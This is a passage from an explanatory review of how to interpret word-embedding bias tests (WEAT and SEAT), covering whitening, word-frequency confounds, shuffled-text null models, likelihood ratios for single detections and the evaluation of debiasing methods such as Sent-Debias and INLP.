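$$z=\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu),\qquad \Sigma^{-1/2}=U\Lambda^{-1/2}U^{\top}$$

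The columns of U are uncorrelated directions of variation in the reference vectors, and Λ lists the variance in each direction. Subtracting μ removes the vectors' common part. The matrix then divides the deviation in each direction by the standard deviation in that direction, giving every direction a variance of 1, and rotates the result back to the original axes. In the invented example, whitening would shrink the irrelevant coordinate eightfold for both target and attribute words, making its contribution to the score 64 times smaller.

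They chose this form of whitening because it changes the vectors as little as possible. The choice does not affect WEAT, because all whitening transformations based on the same Σ differ only by a rotation, which leaves cosines unchanged. A more important choice is the small constant, 0.001, that they add to each variance to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. They did not test other values of this constant or other reference texts.

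### Seventy results before and after

Two of the seven models, labelled SimCSE, are versions of BERT and RoBERTa with extra training that spreads sentence vectors apart. The GloVe model is smaller than the one from 2017. The table shows each model's anisotropy and the number of lists on which it lost or gained significance at .05. It also shows how well each model's cosines match human judgements of similarity, measured by rank correlation with people's ratings of 353 word pairs (WordSim) and of sentence pairs (STS-B).

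| Model | Mean cosine before | Lost | Gained | WordSim | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | .059 | 3 | 0 | .69 → .66 | .71 → .68 |
| GloVe | .192 | 1 | 0 | .48 → .59 | .56 → .60 |
| SimCSE-BERT | .386 | 1 | 3 | .72 → .73 | .84 → .79 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | .475 | 2 | 1 | .54 → .53 | .85 → .81 |
| BERT | .821 | 3 | 2 | .56 → .66 | .63 → .58 |
| RoBERTa | .954 | 0 | 1 | .45 → .56 | .65 → .65 |
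| GPT-2 | .997 | 2 | 3 | .26 → .62 | .43 → .60 |

Whitening lowered the mean cosine to .04 or less in every model. Of the 70 results, 48 kept their status, 12 lost significance and 10 gained it. The number of detections only fell from 44 to 42, but nearly a third of the results switched. A model's mean cosine is a poor guide to how many of its results switch. RoBERTa, one of the most anisotropic models, had one change, while word2vec, the least anisotropic, had three. This is less surprising because a shared offset cancels out of the test.

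Some switches are small, such as SimCSE-BERT's new detection on WEAT 9, where its p-value had already been .052. Others are too large to dismiss as results near a threshold. GPT-2's effect size on WEAT 2 went from −0.87, which links weapons with pleasantness, to 1.05 in the expected direction, and its effect size on WEAT 9 went from −0.01 to 1.55.

Eight of the 12 losses were on the three race lists. BERT lost all three, GPT-2 lost WEAT 4 and 5, and GloVe, word2vec and SimCSE-BERT each lost WEAT 3. Ono and colleagues do not know why the losses cluster there. The results also call for caution because the study may have used the same attribute words for WEAT 4 and 5, when the lists should have different ones. In the appendix, the two lists have identical effects to two decimals in both GloVe and word2vec, before and after whitening.

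### Isolated detections that appear, vanish or persist

Several models in the study had exactly one detection among the three lists for race or the three for gender, but none had exactly one among all ten lists.

| Model | Lists | d before whitening | d after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | WEAT 3, 4, 5 | 0.48*, 0.32, 0.24 | 0.60*, 0.51, 0.54 |
| SimCSE-BERT | WEAT 3, 4, 5 | 0.50*, 0.21, 0.22 | 0.32, 0.43, 0.46 |
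| GPT-2 | WEAT 3, 4, 5 | 1.24*, 0.94*, 0.91* | 0.57*, −0.33, −0.27 |
| SimCSE-BERT | WEAT 6, 7, 8 | 1.55*, 0.47, 0.59 | 1.12*, 1.18*, 0.98* |
| word2vec | WEAT 6, 7, 8 | 1.89*, 0.97*, 1.14* | 1.81*, 0.09, 0.59 |

RoBERTa's racial association is significant only on WEAT 3 both before and after whitening, so a list of significant results would show no change. But all three effect sizes rose, and they are now nearly equal. An effect of 0.51 would be significant with the 32 names per set in WEAT 3 but is not with the 16 in WEAT 4, so after whitening, WEAT 3 is the only significant result just because it has more names. The p-value from Fisher's test for at least two associations falls from .19 to .03. This overstates the evidence, because WEAT 4 and 5 share the same names and perhaps the same attribute words.

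After whitening, SimCSE-BERT's only racial detection disappeared, but the average effect size over the three lists rose from 0.31 to 0.40. An auditor who counted detections would therefore report less racial association, while one who averaged effect sizes would report slightly more. The same model's gender association, detected only on WEAT 6 before whitening, was detected on all three gender lists afterward.

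In GPT-2, by contrast, whitening removed two of the three detections and left one isolated, and the remaining effects have opposite signs. WEAT 3 and 4 are about 2.3 standard errors apart, so chance is a less convincing explanation than for RoBERTa. Since the two lists have the same pleasant and unpleasant words, any real difference must come from the names.

### How far to trust the whitened results

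The best evidence for whitening comes from tests unrelated to social groups. Whitening raised GPT-2's correlation with human ratings from .26 to .62 on WordSim and from .10 to .41 on SimLex-999, a stricter test of word similarity. RoBERTa and BERT also improved on both. Before whitening, GPT-2 failed both positive controls, and BERT and RoBERTa failed one of them, WEAT 2. After whitening, all three models passed both controls.

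Sentence-level STS-B correlations fell significantly after whitening, by .055 in BERT and SimCSE-BERT and by .034 in SimCSE-RoBERTa. SimCSE-RoBERTa also lost a positive control, with its effect on instruments and weapons dropping from 1.47 to 0.15. Whitening magnifies directions in which the vectors barely vary, so it can hide a real association if those directions contain mostly noise. This may also be why word2vec, which had little anisotropy to correct, lost two of its three gender detections.

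Wolfe and Caliskan corrected GPT-2's last layer differently, by removing the eight directions of greatest variance instead of rescaling all directions. The correlation between the model's pleasantness scores and human ratings rose from .32 to .76, and eight of the ten WEAT effects moved in the stereotyped direction. With whitening, only six did. At least two effects must therefore have moved in opposite directions in the two studies, although the studies also used different sentences. Wolfe and Caliskan note that some effects, especially for names, depend on how many directions they remove.

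Hodel and colleagues used next-word probabilities instead of cosines and found all ten effects in the stereotyped direction in GPT-2. Ono and colleagues found six with their original vectors and eight with the whitened ones. But Hodel and colleagues tuned their prompts on GPT-2 partly by looking at these same ten lists, so their result is not independent confirmation. They also found all ten effects in their two Mistral models, which they did not use for tuning.

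Ono and colleagues warn against reading the lost detections as evidence that models are less biased than people thought. Whitening increased some associations and reduced others, which suggests that the measurement is unreliable. They recommend reporting results with and without whitening, so that nobody can select the more convenient set.

### Word frequency can imitate an association

Words also differ in how often they occur, and this affects their vectors. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* proves that a word with no bias in the training text can still get a non-zero WEAT score. The proof covers skip-gram, the usual version of word2vec, and the paper extends it to GloVe. It calls a word w unbiased between two attribute words x and y if the text statistic that the model learns from is the same for w with x as for w with y. If the model reproduces that statistic perfectly,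 the products w · x and w · y both equal some number c. WEAT, however, divides them by the lengths of the vectors:

$$\cos(w,x)-\cos(w,y)=\frac{c}{|w|}\left(\frac{1}{|x|}-\frac{1}{|y|}\right)$$

An unbiased word w here has the same dot product, c, with x and y, but its cosine similarities with them can still differ. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the vectors' lengths, which depend on word frequency, so the difference is zero only if x and y are equally common or c is zero, a case the proof omits. If c is 6 and the lengths of w, x and y are 5, 4 and 3, the cosines are .30 for x and .40 for y, and w appears to lean towards y.

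A full WEAT also subtracts one target set's average score from the other's, which removes the error if c/|w| has the same average in both sets. If it does not, the effect size d can be large even when x and y differ only slightly in frequency, because the bracket multiplies every word's score and so cancels when d divides by the standard deviation. In real embeddings, genuine associations and noise also contribute to the scores, which limits the effect of a small difference in frequency.

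The paper suggests that gender words usually avoid the problem because pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common, whereas pleasant and unpleasant words may not be. But *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) reports that "he" occurs 11.8 million times in the English Wikipedia and "she" 3.5 million times, and both words are on WEAT 7.

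To isolate the effect of frequency, they randomly shuffled all 1.7 billion words of Wikipedia and trained new embeddings on the shuffled text. Each word kept its frequency but lost its context, so the text no longer contained any stereotypes. They did this five times and scored every word against the gender terms of WEAT 7. Common words still scored as male, with large effects for words that occur more than about 10,000 times. In GloVe, rare words scored as female. A list whose X words are more common than its Y words can therefore score closer to "male" than a similar list without that difference in frequency.

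They also tested a simpler measure, the logarithm of how much more often a word appears near male terms than near female terms. It did not clearly depend on word frequency, though it leaned slightly male throughout. However, it misses indirect associations, such as those through synonyms.

In a second experiment, described in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) deleted random sentences containing "he" until about 10,000 occurrences remained, and left "she" almost as common as before. In GloVe, "war" and "battle" then looked more female than "hostess". They found the same kind of distortion when they compared "african" with "european" and "rich" with "poor". They also trained on shuffled text with 78 combinations of settings, and similarity depended on frequency in all of them.

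The most relevant evidence on the race lists comes from 1.12 billion tweets in 214 American metropolitan areas. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) adapted an embedding to each area and ran WEAT with the standard names. Residents of areas with higher anti-Black scores also showed more anti-Black bias on the implicit association test (a standardised coefficient of 0.23). After the researchers controlled for how often Black names appeared in the tweets, the coefficient fell to 0.06 and was no longer significant. Their explanation is that positive words are more common than negative ones, so embeddings tend to place rare words near negative words. Black names are rare on Twitter in areas where few Black people live, so they score as more unpleasant there.

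Frequency might also explain why whitening removed so many racial detections. In the shuffling experiments, the two directions of greatest variance mostly reflected frequency, and whitening shrinks high-variance directions. Nobody has tested this explanation on Ono and colleagues' results, and it does not fit SimCSE-RoBERTa, whose three racial effects all increased after whitening.

### A null model from shuffled text

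The permutation test cannot separate frequency from meaning. If African American names are rarer than European American names, and rarity alone moves a name towards the unpleasant words, the names are not exchangeable and the test will correctly reject its null hypothesis. Shuffled text provides a null model that includes the difference in frequency:

1. Shuffle all the words of the training text.
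2. Train a new embedding on it with the original settings.
3. Run the word list and record d, along with the unstandardised difference m(X) − m(Y), since d can be large when the cosines barely differ.
4. Repeat with new shuffles, and compare the original result with the distribution of shuffled ones.

Suppose WEAT 3 gives d = 0.60 on the real text, which is significant in a permutation test, and the shuffled texts give a mean of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The real result is then only half a standard deviation above what frequency alone produces. If the shuffled texts averaged zero with the same standard deviation, the real result would be three standard deviations above their mean, and frequency would be a poor explanation.

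Quigley (2026), in *Matched-Null Testing of Word Embedding Geometry*, applied this approach to general properties of embeddings, though not to WEAT. One property was how much the neighbourhoods of nearby words overlap. Skip-gram vectors trained on real text had more overlap than random points with the same covariance, but vectors trained on shuffled text reproduced 91% of the excess, so little of it appears to reflect the structure of language. For another property, the number of dimensions the vectors locally occupy, the shuffled-text vectors reproduced at most 13% of the departure from random points, so that result depends mostly on which words occur together.

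The main obstacle is computing time. Quigley used three shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value, counting the real result, was 1/4, or .25. Reaching .05 takes 19 shuffles, and reaching the Bonferroni threshold for ten lists takes 199. In the 2023 study, training one GloVe model took about 50 hours on a desktop computer, so training 19 would take about 40 days, but the same shuffled embeddings can be used for all ten lists.

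Retraining a large language model this way is impractical. An easier check is to reshuffle names between the two groups, swapping only names of similar frequency. This works on any model if the auditor has its vectors and word counts from the training text or a similar text. It fails when the two groups hardly overlap in frequency, because almost no names can then be swapped.

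## How much one detection among several should change a belief

How much a single detection should change a belief depends on whether the lists measure one trait repeatedly or several stereotypes once each. WEAT 3, 4 and 5 all test for racial bias, so a significant result on WEAT 3 alone seems to conflict with the results on the other two. A significant result on WEAT 6 (career and family) doesn't conflict with non-significant results on WEAT 9 (illness) and WEAT 10 (age), because a model can link women with family without linking old people with unpleasantness.

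### One trait or separate stereotypes

Measurement theory has a model for each case. In a reflective model, one underlying trait causes the scores on all the indicators, as depression causes both poor sleep and low mood. VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, writes the score on indicator i as

$$X_i=\lambda_i\eta+\varepsilon_i$$

where η is the trait, λᵢ is how strongly the indicator responds to it, and εᵢ is random error. In a formative model, the indicators make up the construct:

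$$\eta=\sum_i\lambda_iX_i+\varepsilon$$

Socioeconomic status is a common example of something measured with formative indicators. A pay rise increases a person's status without giving them more education. Kruasom (2026) points out in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* that formative indicators need not correlate, so disagreement between them is no sign of a bad measure. He adds that the same label can call for different models, depending on how a researcher defines it. "Gender bias" is such a label. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) leaves open whether it has one cause inside a model or is the sum of several independent ones.

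VanderWeele describes a case similar to an isolated detection. A study of 76,362 nurses measured social integration by adding up four items: attendance at religious services, participation in community groups, number of close friends and marital status. Nurses in the top quarter had a 21% lower rate of coronary heart disease than those in the bottom quarter. But when the researchers examined the items separately, only religious attendance showed an association, and the estimates for the other three were close to zero. VanderWeele therefore doubts that social integration acts on health as a single trait. Three non-significant results from lists of eight words are much less informative than these near-zero estimates, which come from a very large sample.

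The reflective model suits the race lists because all three are supposed to measure the same association. If only one detects it, that inconsistency needs an explanation, such as low power or an odd choice of words. VanderWeele's equations also suggest a test. If an intervention on the model changes the trait, the score on every list should change in proportion to its λ. If further training clearly weakened the association on WEAT 3 but left clear associations on WEAT 4 and 5 unchanged, the lists would not be measuring one trait.

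WEAT 7 and 8 are also close to repeated measurements. May and colleagues expected them to agree because both represent the same divide, mathematics and science versus arts and language. A model could link men with mathematics and not with science, but the lists share so many words that a detection on only one of them is more likely to be an inconsistency.

A detection on WEAT 6 alone can be a complete finding about career and family, even if the mathematics and science lists show no association. But it doesn't establish gender bias in general. van der Wal and colleagues describe treating men as the default as a possible component of gender bias, and none of the ten standard lists measures that.

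Running the battery on a single model can't show which reading is right, because a shared trait makes scores rise and fall together across many models. Even with many models, the scores may correlate because the tests share a method. Van der Wal and colleagues would expect the strongest correlation between two WEATs for the same racial bias, a weaker one between WEATs for different racial biases, and none between unrelated biases measured in different ways. If WEAT 3 correlated as strongly with the disease list as with WEAT 4, the correlation would probably come from the method.

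### The probability of exactly one detection

Lakens and Etz (2017), in *Too True to be Bad*, show how to weigh a mixture of significant and non-significant results. If each of n independent tests has a probability θ of being significant, the probability of exactly k significant results is

$$\frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}\,\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}$$

Without an association, θ is .05. With a real association on every list, θ is the power. For exactly one detection in three tests, this gives:

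- no association: 3 × .05 × .95² = .135
- a general association, power .8: 3 × .8 × .2² = .096
- a general association, power .3: 3 × .3 × .7² = .441

With strong tests, a single detection counts slightly against a general association, because such tests should have found it two or three times. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another, is .096/.135, or 0.7. With weak tests, the ratio is 3.3 in favour of a general association. A single detection stops favouring a general association when power exceeds about 76%. But two significant results out of three favour a real effect by 54 to 1 at a power of .8, as Lakens and Etz calculate.

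A third hypothesis is that the model has exactly one real association and the auditor doesn't know in advance which list it is on. The test then gives exactly one detection if it detects the real association and finds nothing on the other lists, or if it misses the real association and gives a false detection on one other list. The table shows the probability of exactly one detection under each hypothesis.

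| Hypothesis | 3 tests, power .8 | 3 tests, power .3 | 10 tests, power .8 | 10 tests, power .3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No association | .135 | .135 | .315 | .315 |
| Association on every list | .096 | .441 | .000004 | .121 |
| Association on one list only | .741 | .337 | .564 | .398 |

With ten tests, the hypothesis of "an association on every list" means that the model has picked up all ten associations that psychologists found in people. If that is true and the tests have high power, getting only one detection is almost impossible. Only one detection counts against the hypothesis even at a power of 30%, and counts in its favour only if the power is between 5% and about 17%.

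The narrow hypothesis always predicts the result better than no association does, but with ten strong tests the likelihood ratio is only 1.8. If the auditor had named the list in advance, the ratio would have been .8/.05, or 16. It is lower here because the hypothesis spreads its probability evenly over ten lists, which puts nine tenths of it on lists where the test found no association.

### What a very small p-value changes

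These calculations treat a p-value of .049 and one of .00001 alike, as Lakens and Etz point out. To use the p-value itself, convert it to a z-score. If a real association would give an average z-score of δ, the likelihood ratio for that list is approximately

$$\exp\left(\delta z-\tfrac12\delta^2\right)$$

In a one-sided test at .05, a power of .8 corresponds to δ = 2.49 and a power of .3 to δ = 1.12. The table gives the likelihood ratios relative to no association when one list is significant and the auditor knows only that the others are not significant.

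| Hypothesis | Only p < .05 known | p = .04 | p = .0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 lists, every list, power .8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 21 |
| 3 lists, every list, power .3 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 19 |
| 3 lists, one list only, power .8 | 5.5 | 1.3 | 157 |
| 3 lists, one list only, power .3 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 12 |
| 10 lists, every list, power .8 | 0.00001 | 0.000003 | 0.0004 |
| 10 lists, every list, power .3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
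| 10 lists, one list only, power .8 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 47 |
| 10 lists, one list only, power .3 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

A p-value of .04 on one of ten lists is almost no evidence of an association. If the tests are strong, it counts slightly against a narrow association, which would usually have given a smaller p-value. A p-value of .0001 makes chance a poor explanation in most rows, but the idea that all ten associations are present and easy to detect remains implausible.

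The lists also differ in power, so it matters which list shows the association. If the true effect size is 0.7, the power is about 88% on WEAT 3 and 63% on WEAT 4 and 5. A detection on WEAT 3 alone then favours a general racial association by 2.7 to 1, whereas a detection on WEAT 4 alone counts against it, with a likelihood ratio of 0.6.

The same method applies to RoBERTa's z-scores on the race lists (1.93, 0.88 and 0.67). These scores are about ten times as likely with a racial association of d = 0.4 on all three lists as with no association, or nine times if we leave out WEAT 5, which repeats the names in WEAT 4. With an effect of 0.4 on WEAT 3 alone, they are about six times as likely as with no association. The data therefore slightly favour an association on all three lists over one on WEAT 3 alone. However, these ratios overstate the evidence, because 0.4 is close to the effects that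 Ono and colleagues had already observed.

### Lists that depend on one another

These figures assume independent tests. If WEAT 4 and 5 always gave the same result, exactly one detection among the race lists could only come from WEAT 3. That result would have a probability of .05 × .95 = .048 with no association, .16 with a general association and a power of .8, and .21 with a general association and a power of .3. At a power of .8, the likelihood ratio would rise from 0.7 to 3.4, because the two missing detections would count as one.

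Results on different lists can also be dependent because they all come from the same model's vectors. Suppose an auditor thinks that a model has all ten associations but doesn't know whether the test works well on it. The auditor considers it equally likely that the test's power is .8 on every list or .1 on every list. The probability of exactly one detection in ten is .19. If detections were independent and the power were .45 on every list, the same average, the probability would be .02. Nine non-detections with a common cause are much weaker evidence against a general association than nine independent ones.

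### Whether the tests can show absence

May and colleagues argue that SEAT, like WEAT, "can detect presence of bias, but not its absence". They reason partly that the models learn from ordinary text without any mechanism to control bias, so the models probably carry associations whether or not a test finds them. They also warn against using the number of significant results as a measure of bias.

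*Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the formula. If X and Y each contain one word with a score of 0.3 and one with −0.3, the two sets have the same mean and d is zero, although every word is closer to one attribute set than to the other. WEAT only detects a difference between the average associations of X and Y. The paper's own definition of bias, however, is too broad. It counts a set of words as biased if any word is even slightly closer to one group than to another, and since two averages of cosines are almost never exactly equal, practically every model is biased by that standard.

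The claim about ordinary text is plausible. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak cite research showing that text links women with typically female occupations more strongly than actual employment does. But if the prior probability of an association is already high, a detection can raise it only a little. The table shows how one result at the .05 level changes the probability that a list has a real association.

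| Probability before | Power | After a detection | After no detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | .8 | 40% | 1% |
| 50% | .8 | 94% | 17% |
| 95% | .8 | 99.7% | 80% |
| 95% | .4 | 99.3% | 92% |

The first row uses an example from Lakens and Etz, in which a sceptic who sees a significant result still thinks an effect is less likely than no effect. The other extreme, someone who starts out 95% sure that the association exists, is closer to May and colleagues' view. That person learns more from a failure to detect the association than from a detection, particularly if the test is strong. May and colleagues are right that an association remains likely after a null result, but the null result is still evidence against it.

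A long list can also show that an association is small, though not that it is exactly zero. If the observed d is 0, effects larger than the significance threshold in either direction (0.41 on WEAT 3 and 0.82 on lists with eight words per set) fit the data poorly. Ruling out effects above 0.2 would take about 136 words per set, so the standard lists are too short to show that a model has almost no association. WEAT 3 can still show that a large association is unlikely, at least for similar names.

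A model trained on ordinary text probably has some social associations, but it doesn't follow that all eight social lists are equally likely to show one. We also can't assume the same of models whose developers trained them to avoid stereotypes.

### Detections that mislead

The other half of the argument, that a detection shows the presence of bias, holds only if the actual false-detection rate is 5%. Lakens and Etz consider an experiment with 70% power, where a significant result favours a real effect by 14 to 1. If flexible analysis raises the false-detection rate to 20%, it also raises the power to 89%, and the ratio falls to .89/.20, or about 4.5 (the paper prints 3.56). At a false-detection rate of 50%, the ratio is 1.9.

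Word frequency, anisotropy and repeated templates can make WEAT results significant in a model with no relevant association. If this happens for 30% of lists, a detection by a test with a power of .8 has a likelihood ratio of 2.7, instead of 16 at a 5% false positive rate. If the power is .3, the ratio is 1 and the detection should not change the belief.

These errors are harder to notice when people already strongly expect the result. ELMo's significant result on WEAT 5 matched what many researchers expected of a model trained on ordinary text, but it came from faulty code. The published detection on WEAT 5 was therefore no reason to believe in a racial association, although that belief may well have been right, since the corrected effect on WEAT 3 was in the expected direction.

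### Flowers, insects and other controls

When a model fails the positive controls (WEAT 1 and 2), Ono and colleagues consider geometric distortion a more likely reason than a real lack of association. GPT-2 fits this explanation because it failed the controls but passed them after whitening.

The two lists work as controls because the test would miss even a true effect of 1.0, well below the 2017 results, only about 3% of the time. A failed control is therefore a good reason to suspect the set-up, and an auditor can then learn very little from the non-significant results on the social lists.

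Of the six single-word tests in May and colleagues' published selection for GPT, only WEAT 3, which tests whether African American names are associated with unpleasantness, was significant before correction (d = 0.60). WEAT 1, which tests whether flowers are associated with pleasantness more than insects are, had an effect of just 0.20. GPT's poor handling of single words is a likelier explanation than a model that learned the racial association but barely learned the one for flowers and insects, especially as the racial effect fell to 0.19 with sentences.

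Van der Wal and colleagues describe a related problem with prompts. A small model may answer a bias questionnaire almost at random because it doesn't understand the instructions, and so appear less biased than a large one. A control that also requires understanding the instructions would reveal this.

Passing WEAT 1 and 2 doesn't validate the other tests. Their targets are common nouns, so a pass doesn't establish that the model has reliable vectors for names such as "Lakisha", which may be rare or split into several pieces. They share their pleasant and unpleasant words with WEAT 3 and 4 but have no words in common with WEAT 7 and 8. For WEAT 7 and 8, an auditor could check whether words that are male or female by definition, such as "uncle" and "aunt", are closer to the matching male or female terms. The difference between flowers and insects is also so strong that a test can detect it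 and still miss an effect of 0.4.

The standard battery has no negative control, a list on which the test should find nothing. The neutral words that Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak use for comparison could supply one. Their set includes neutral words about people because any word about people may lie closer to the names of social groups. Another control could compare common European American names with rare ones. If the common names scored as significantly more pleasant, rarity alone could explain a detection on the race lists.

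### Why the only significant effect is usually too large

Even a correct detection tends to exaggerate the association, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse. On a list with eight words per set, the estimated effect must reach 0.82 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.3, every significant result therefore overstates it by a factor of at least 2.7.

*Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* illustrates how significant results can overstate an effect. In its example of a two-sided test with 33 people per group and a true effect of 0.20, the observed effect would have to reach about 0.49 to be significant. Gelman and Carlin named the average overstatement among significant results the exaggeration ratio. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) puts this ratio at about 2.9 for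 a power of .13, the median power in its analysis of clinical trials.

For word lists, the normal approximation gives these averages for significant results in a one-sided test at .05:

| Words per target set | Smallest significant d | Average significant d if the true d is 0.3 | If the true d is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.82 | 1.08 | 1.18 |
| 16 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 32 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.76 |

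On the shortest of these lists, true effects of 0.3 and 0.7 look almost the same once they are significant. Correcting for multiple tests reduces false detections, but it makes the estimated size of the remaining effects less accurate. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) explains that this happens because the correction lowers the power. With a Bonferroni correction for ten lists, significant estimates of a true effect of 0.7 would average about 1.5 on a list with eight words per set.

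Low power is a better reason to distrust the size of an effect than to deny that it exists. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) calls it a fallacy to find a significant result more impressive because the test had little power, since noise can also carry a result past the threshold. But such a result can still be worthwhile evidence, as Lengersdorff and Lamm argue in *Powerful Myths*. By the formula above, the likelihood ratio for a single list with p = .04 is 3.8 if the power is .3 and 3.5 if it is .8.

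If the lists measure one trait, the auditor should estimate the effect from all of them, including the non-significant ones. Lakens and Etz recommend a meta-analysis of the whole set. RoBERTa's effects on WEAT 3, 4 and 5 are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and their average weighted by the number of names is 0.38. The best estimate for WEAT 3 is therefore closer to 0.38 than to 0.48. The auditor can't adjust a lone detection on WEAT 6 this way, because averaging a career association with the results for illness and age would mix different stereotypes. The auditor needs to test new names and new career and family words instead, and should expect a smaller effect.

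## What a single remaining detection shows after debiasing

In debiasing studies, researchers run several association tests on a model, alter the model to remove its bias, and run the same tests again. Often only one association is still significant. It may reflect a part of the bias that the method can't remove, it may have been the largest association to begin with, or it may be a chance result.

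### The usual evaluation

Sent-Debias, a method from Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, removes gender from the vectors of a sentence encoder in four steps:

1. Choose word pairs that differ only in gender, such as "man" and "woman".
2. Find sentences with these words in five text collections, including Wikipedia articles and film reviews, and copy each sentence with the other word of the pair in its place.
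3. Compute the model's vectors for all the sentences and find the k main directions in which the paired sentences differ, v₁ to vₖ.
4. Subtract from every sentence vector h the part that lies along those directions:

$$\hat h=h-\sum_{j=1}^{k}(h\cdot v_j)\,v_j$$

They then ran six gender SEATs: WEAT 6, 7 and 8, and May and colleagues' second versions (6b, 7b and 8b). They reported effect sizes but no p-values. Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, later added p-values for the debiased BERT.

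| List | Gender words | d in BERT | d after Sent-Debias | p after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT 6 (career / family) | Names | 0.477 | −0.096 | .69 |
| WEAT 6b (career / family) | Group terms | 0.108 | −0.437 | .997 |
| WEAT 7 (math / arts) | Group terms | 0.253 | 0.194 | .12 |
| WEAT 7b (math / arts) | Names | 0.254 | 0.194 | .12 |
| WEAT 8 (science / arts) | Group terms | 0.399 | −0.075 | .64 |
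| WEAT 8b (science / arts) | Names | 0.636 | 0.540 | .002 |
| Average absolute value | | 0.354 | 0.256 | |

Only WEAT 8b is still significant. (The text of the 2024 paper reports no significant result for four of the six lists, but its table shows five.) Yarrabelly and colleagues concluded that SEAT is not an effective measure of bias in BERT, but that doesn't follow from these p-values, because a good test would also find few associations if the debiasing had worked. They are right, however, that a non-significant result doesn't prove a reduction.

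The p-value of .997 on WEAT 6b points to a reversed association, since a test in the other direction would have given a p-value of .003. Debiasing turned a weak link between men and careers into a stronger link between women and careers.

Counting each word once, instead of each sentence, could raise the p-value for WEAT 8b from .002 to about .14, which would eliminate the one remaining detection.

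The ELMo results in the 2020 paper are also suspect because the effect on WEAT 6 before debiasing, −0.380, matches the value from May and colleagues' faulty code. Liang and colleagues therefore probably debiased and tested vectors with the same fault.

### What the average leaves out

The average absolute effect in BERT fell by 28%, from 0.354 to 0.256. Of the six associations averaged, two almost vanished, two fell slightly, one reversed and grew, and the largest fell by only 15%.

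An average of absolute values also can't be expected to reach zero, because each d varies around zero by chance even if a model has no association on any list. The average absolute value of d is then about 0.8 times its standard deviation. With eight words per set, that gives 0.40 if the templates make no difference, or 0.14 if all 64 sentences are independent. BERT's averages before and after debiasing both lie between these two values. Liang and colleagues used the average of 0.298 for a version of the method with simple templates to argue that varied sentences work better, but that average also lies in this range.

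Gandhi and colleagues suggest that their 2026 method may do less well on some of SEAT's word lists, but readers can't check this because they report only averages. Their averages for BERT after ordinary fine-tuning (0.62 for gender, 0.62 for race and 0.49 for religion) are identical to published averages for BERT without fine-tuning, so it is unclear what the baseline measures. They also write in the main text that they trained each model once, but in the appendix they describe averages over five seeds (random starting points).

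Other researchers have stopped relying on the test. In *MABEL*, He, Xia and colleagues (2022) moved their SEAT results to an appendix, citing the test's counterintuitive results, high variance across identical runs and weak relationship with unfair decisions. They also note that several methods that score well on SEAT show no similar gains elsewhere.

### A comparison of five methods

The standard comparison of debiasing methods comes from Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques for Pre-trained Language Models*. It covers BERT, ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT), RoBERTa and GPT-2, and five methods:

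- Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) trains the model further on Wikipedia sentences, with copies in which words such as "he" and "she" change places.
- Dropout also trains the model further on Wikipedia, while switching off more of its internal connections at random.
- Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a simple classifier to detect gender in the vectors, removes the directions it relies on, and repeats this up to 80 times.
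- Sent-Debias works as described above.
- Self-Debias lowers the probability of words that the model would favour after a prompt asking for discriminatory text. It leaves the vectors unchanged, so SEAT can't evaluate it.

The table shows the effect sizes for gender in two of the models. An asterisk marks p < .01.

| Model | 6 | 6b | 7 | 7b | 8 | 8b | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.93* | 0.09 | −0.12 | 0.94* | 0.78* | 0.86* | 0.62 |
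| with CDA | 0.85* | 0.19 | −0.28 | 1.34* | 0.83* | 0.85* | 0.72 |
| with Dropout | 1.14* | 0.32 | 0.14 | 1.18* | 0.88* | 0.94* | 0.76 |
| with INLP | 0.32 | −0.35 | −0.26 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| with Sent-Debias | 0.35 | −0.30 | −0.63 | 0.46* | 0.41 | 0.46* | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.22 | −0.29 | 0.11 |
| with CDA | 0.16 | −0.03 | 0.90* | 0.87* | 0.52* | 0.40 | 0.48 |
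| with Dropout | 0.17 | −0.04 | 0.87* | 0.87* | 0.53* | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| with INLP | 0.11 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.24 | −0.30 | 0.12 |
| with Sent-Debias | 0.09 | −0.08 | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.31 | −0.67 | 0.25 |

Both studies tested the same size and version of BERT, but their values before debiasing differ widely. On WEAT 7b, Liang and colleagues found 0.25 and Meade and colleagues found 0.94. That gap is larger than the change Sent-Debias made to BERT's value on any list in either study, so an association still detected after debiasing in one set-up may not be detected in the other.

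Meade and colleagues also tested seven lists for race and four for religion. Combining all the lists with four models and the four debiasing methods that SEAT can evaluate gives 272 before-and-after comparisons. Debiasing removed a significant association in 27 of the 144 comparisons that started with one, and created one in 15 of the 128 that started without one.

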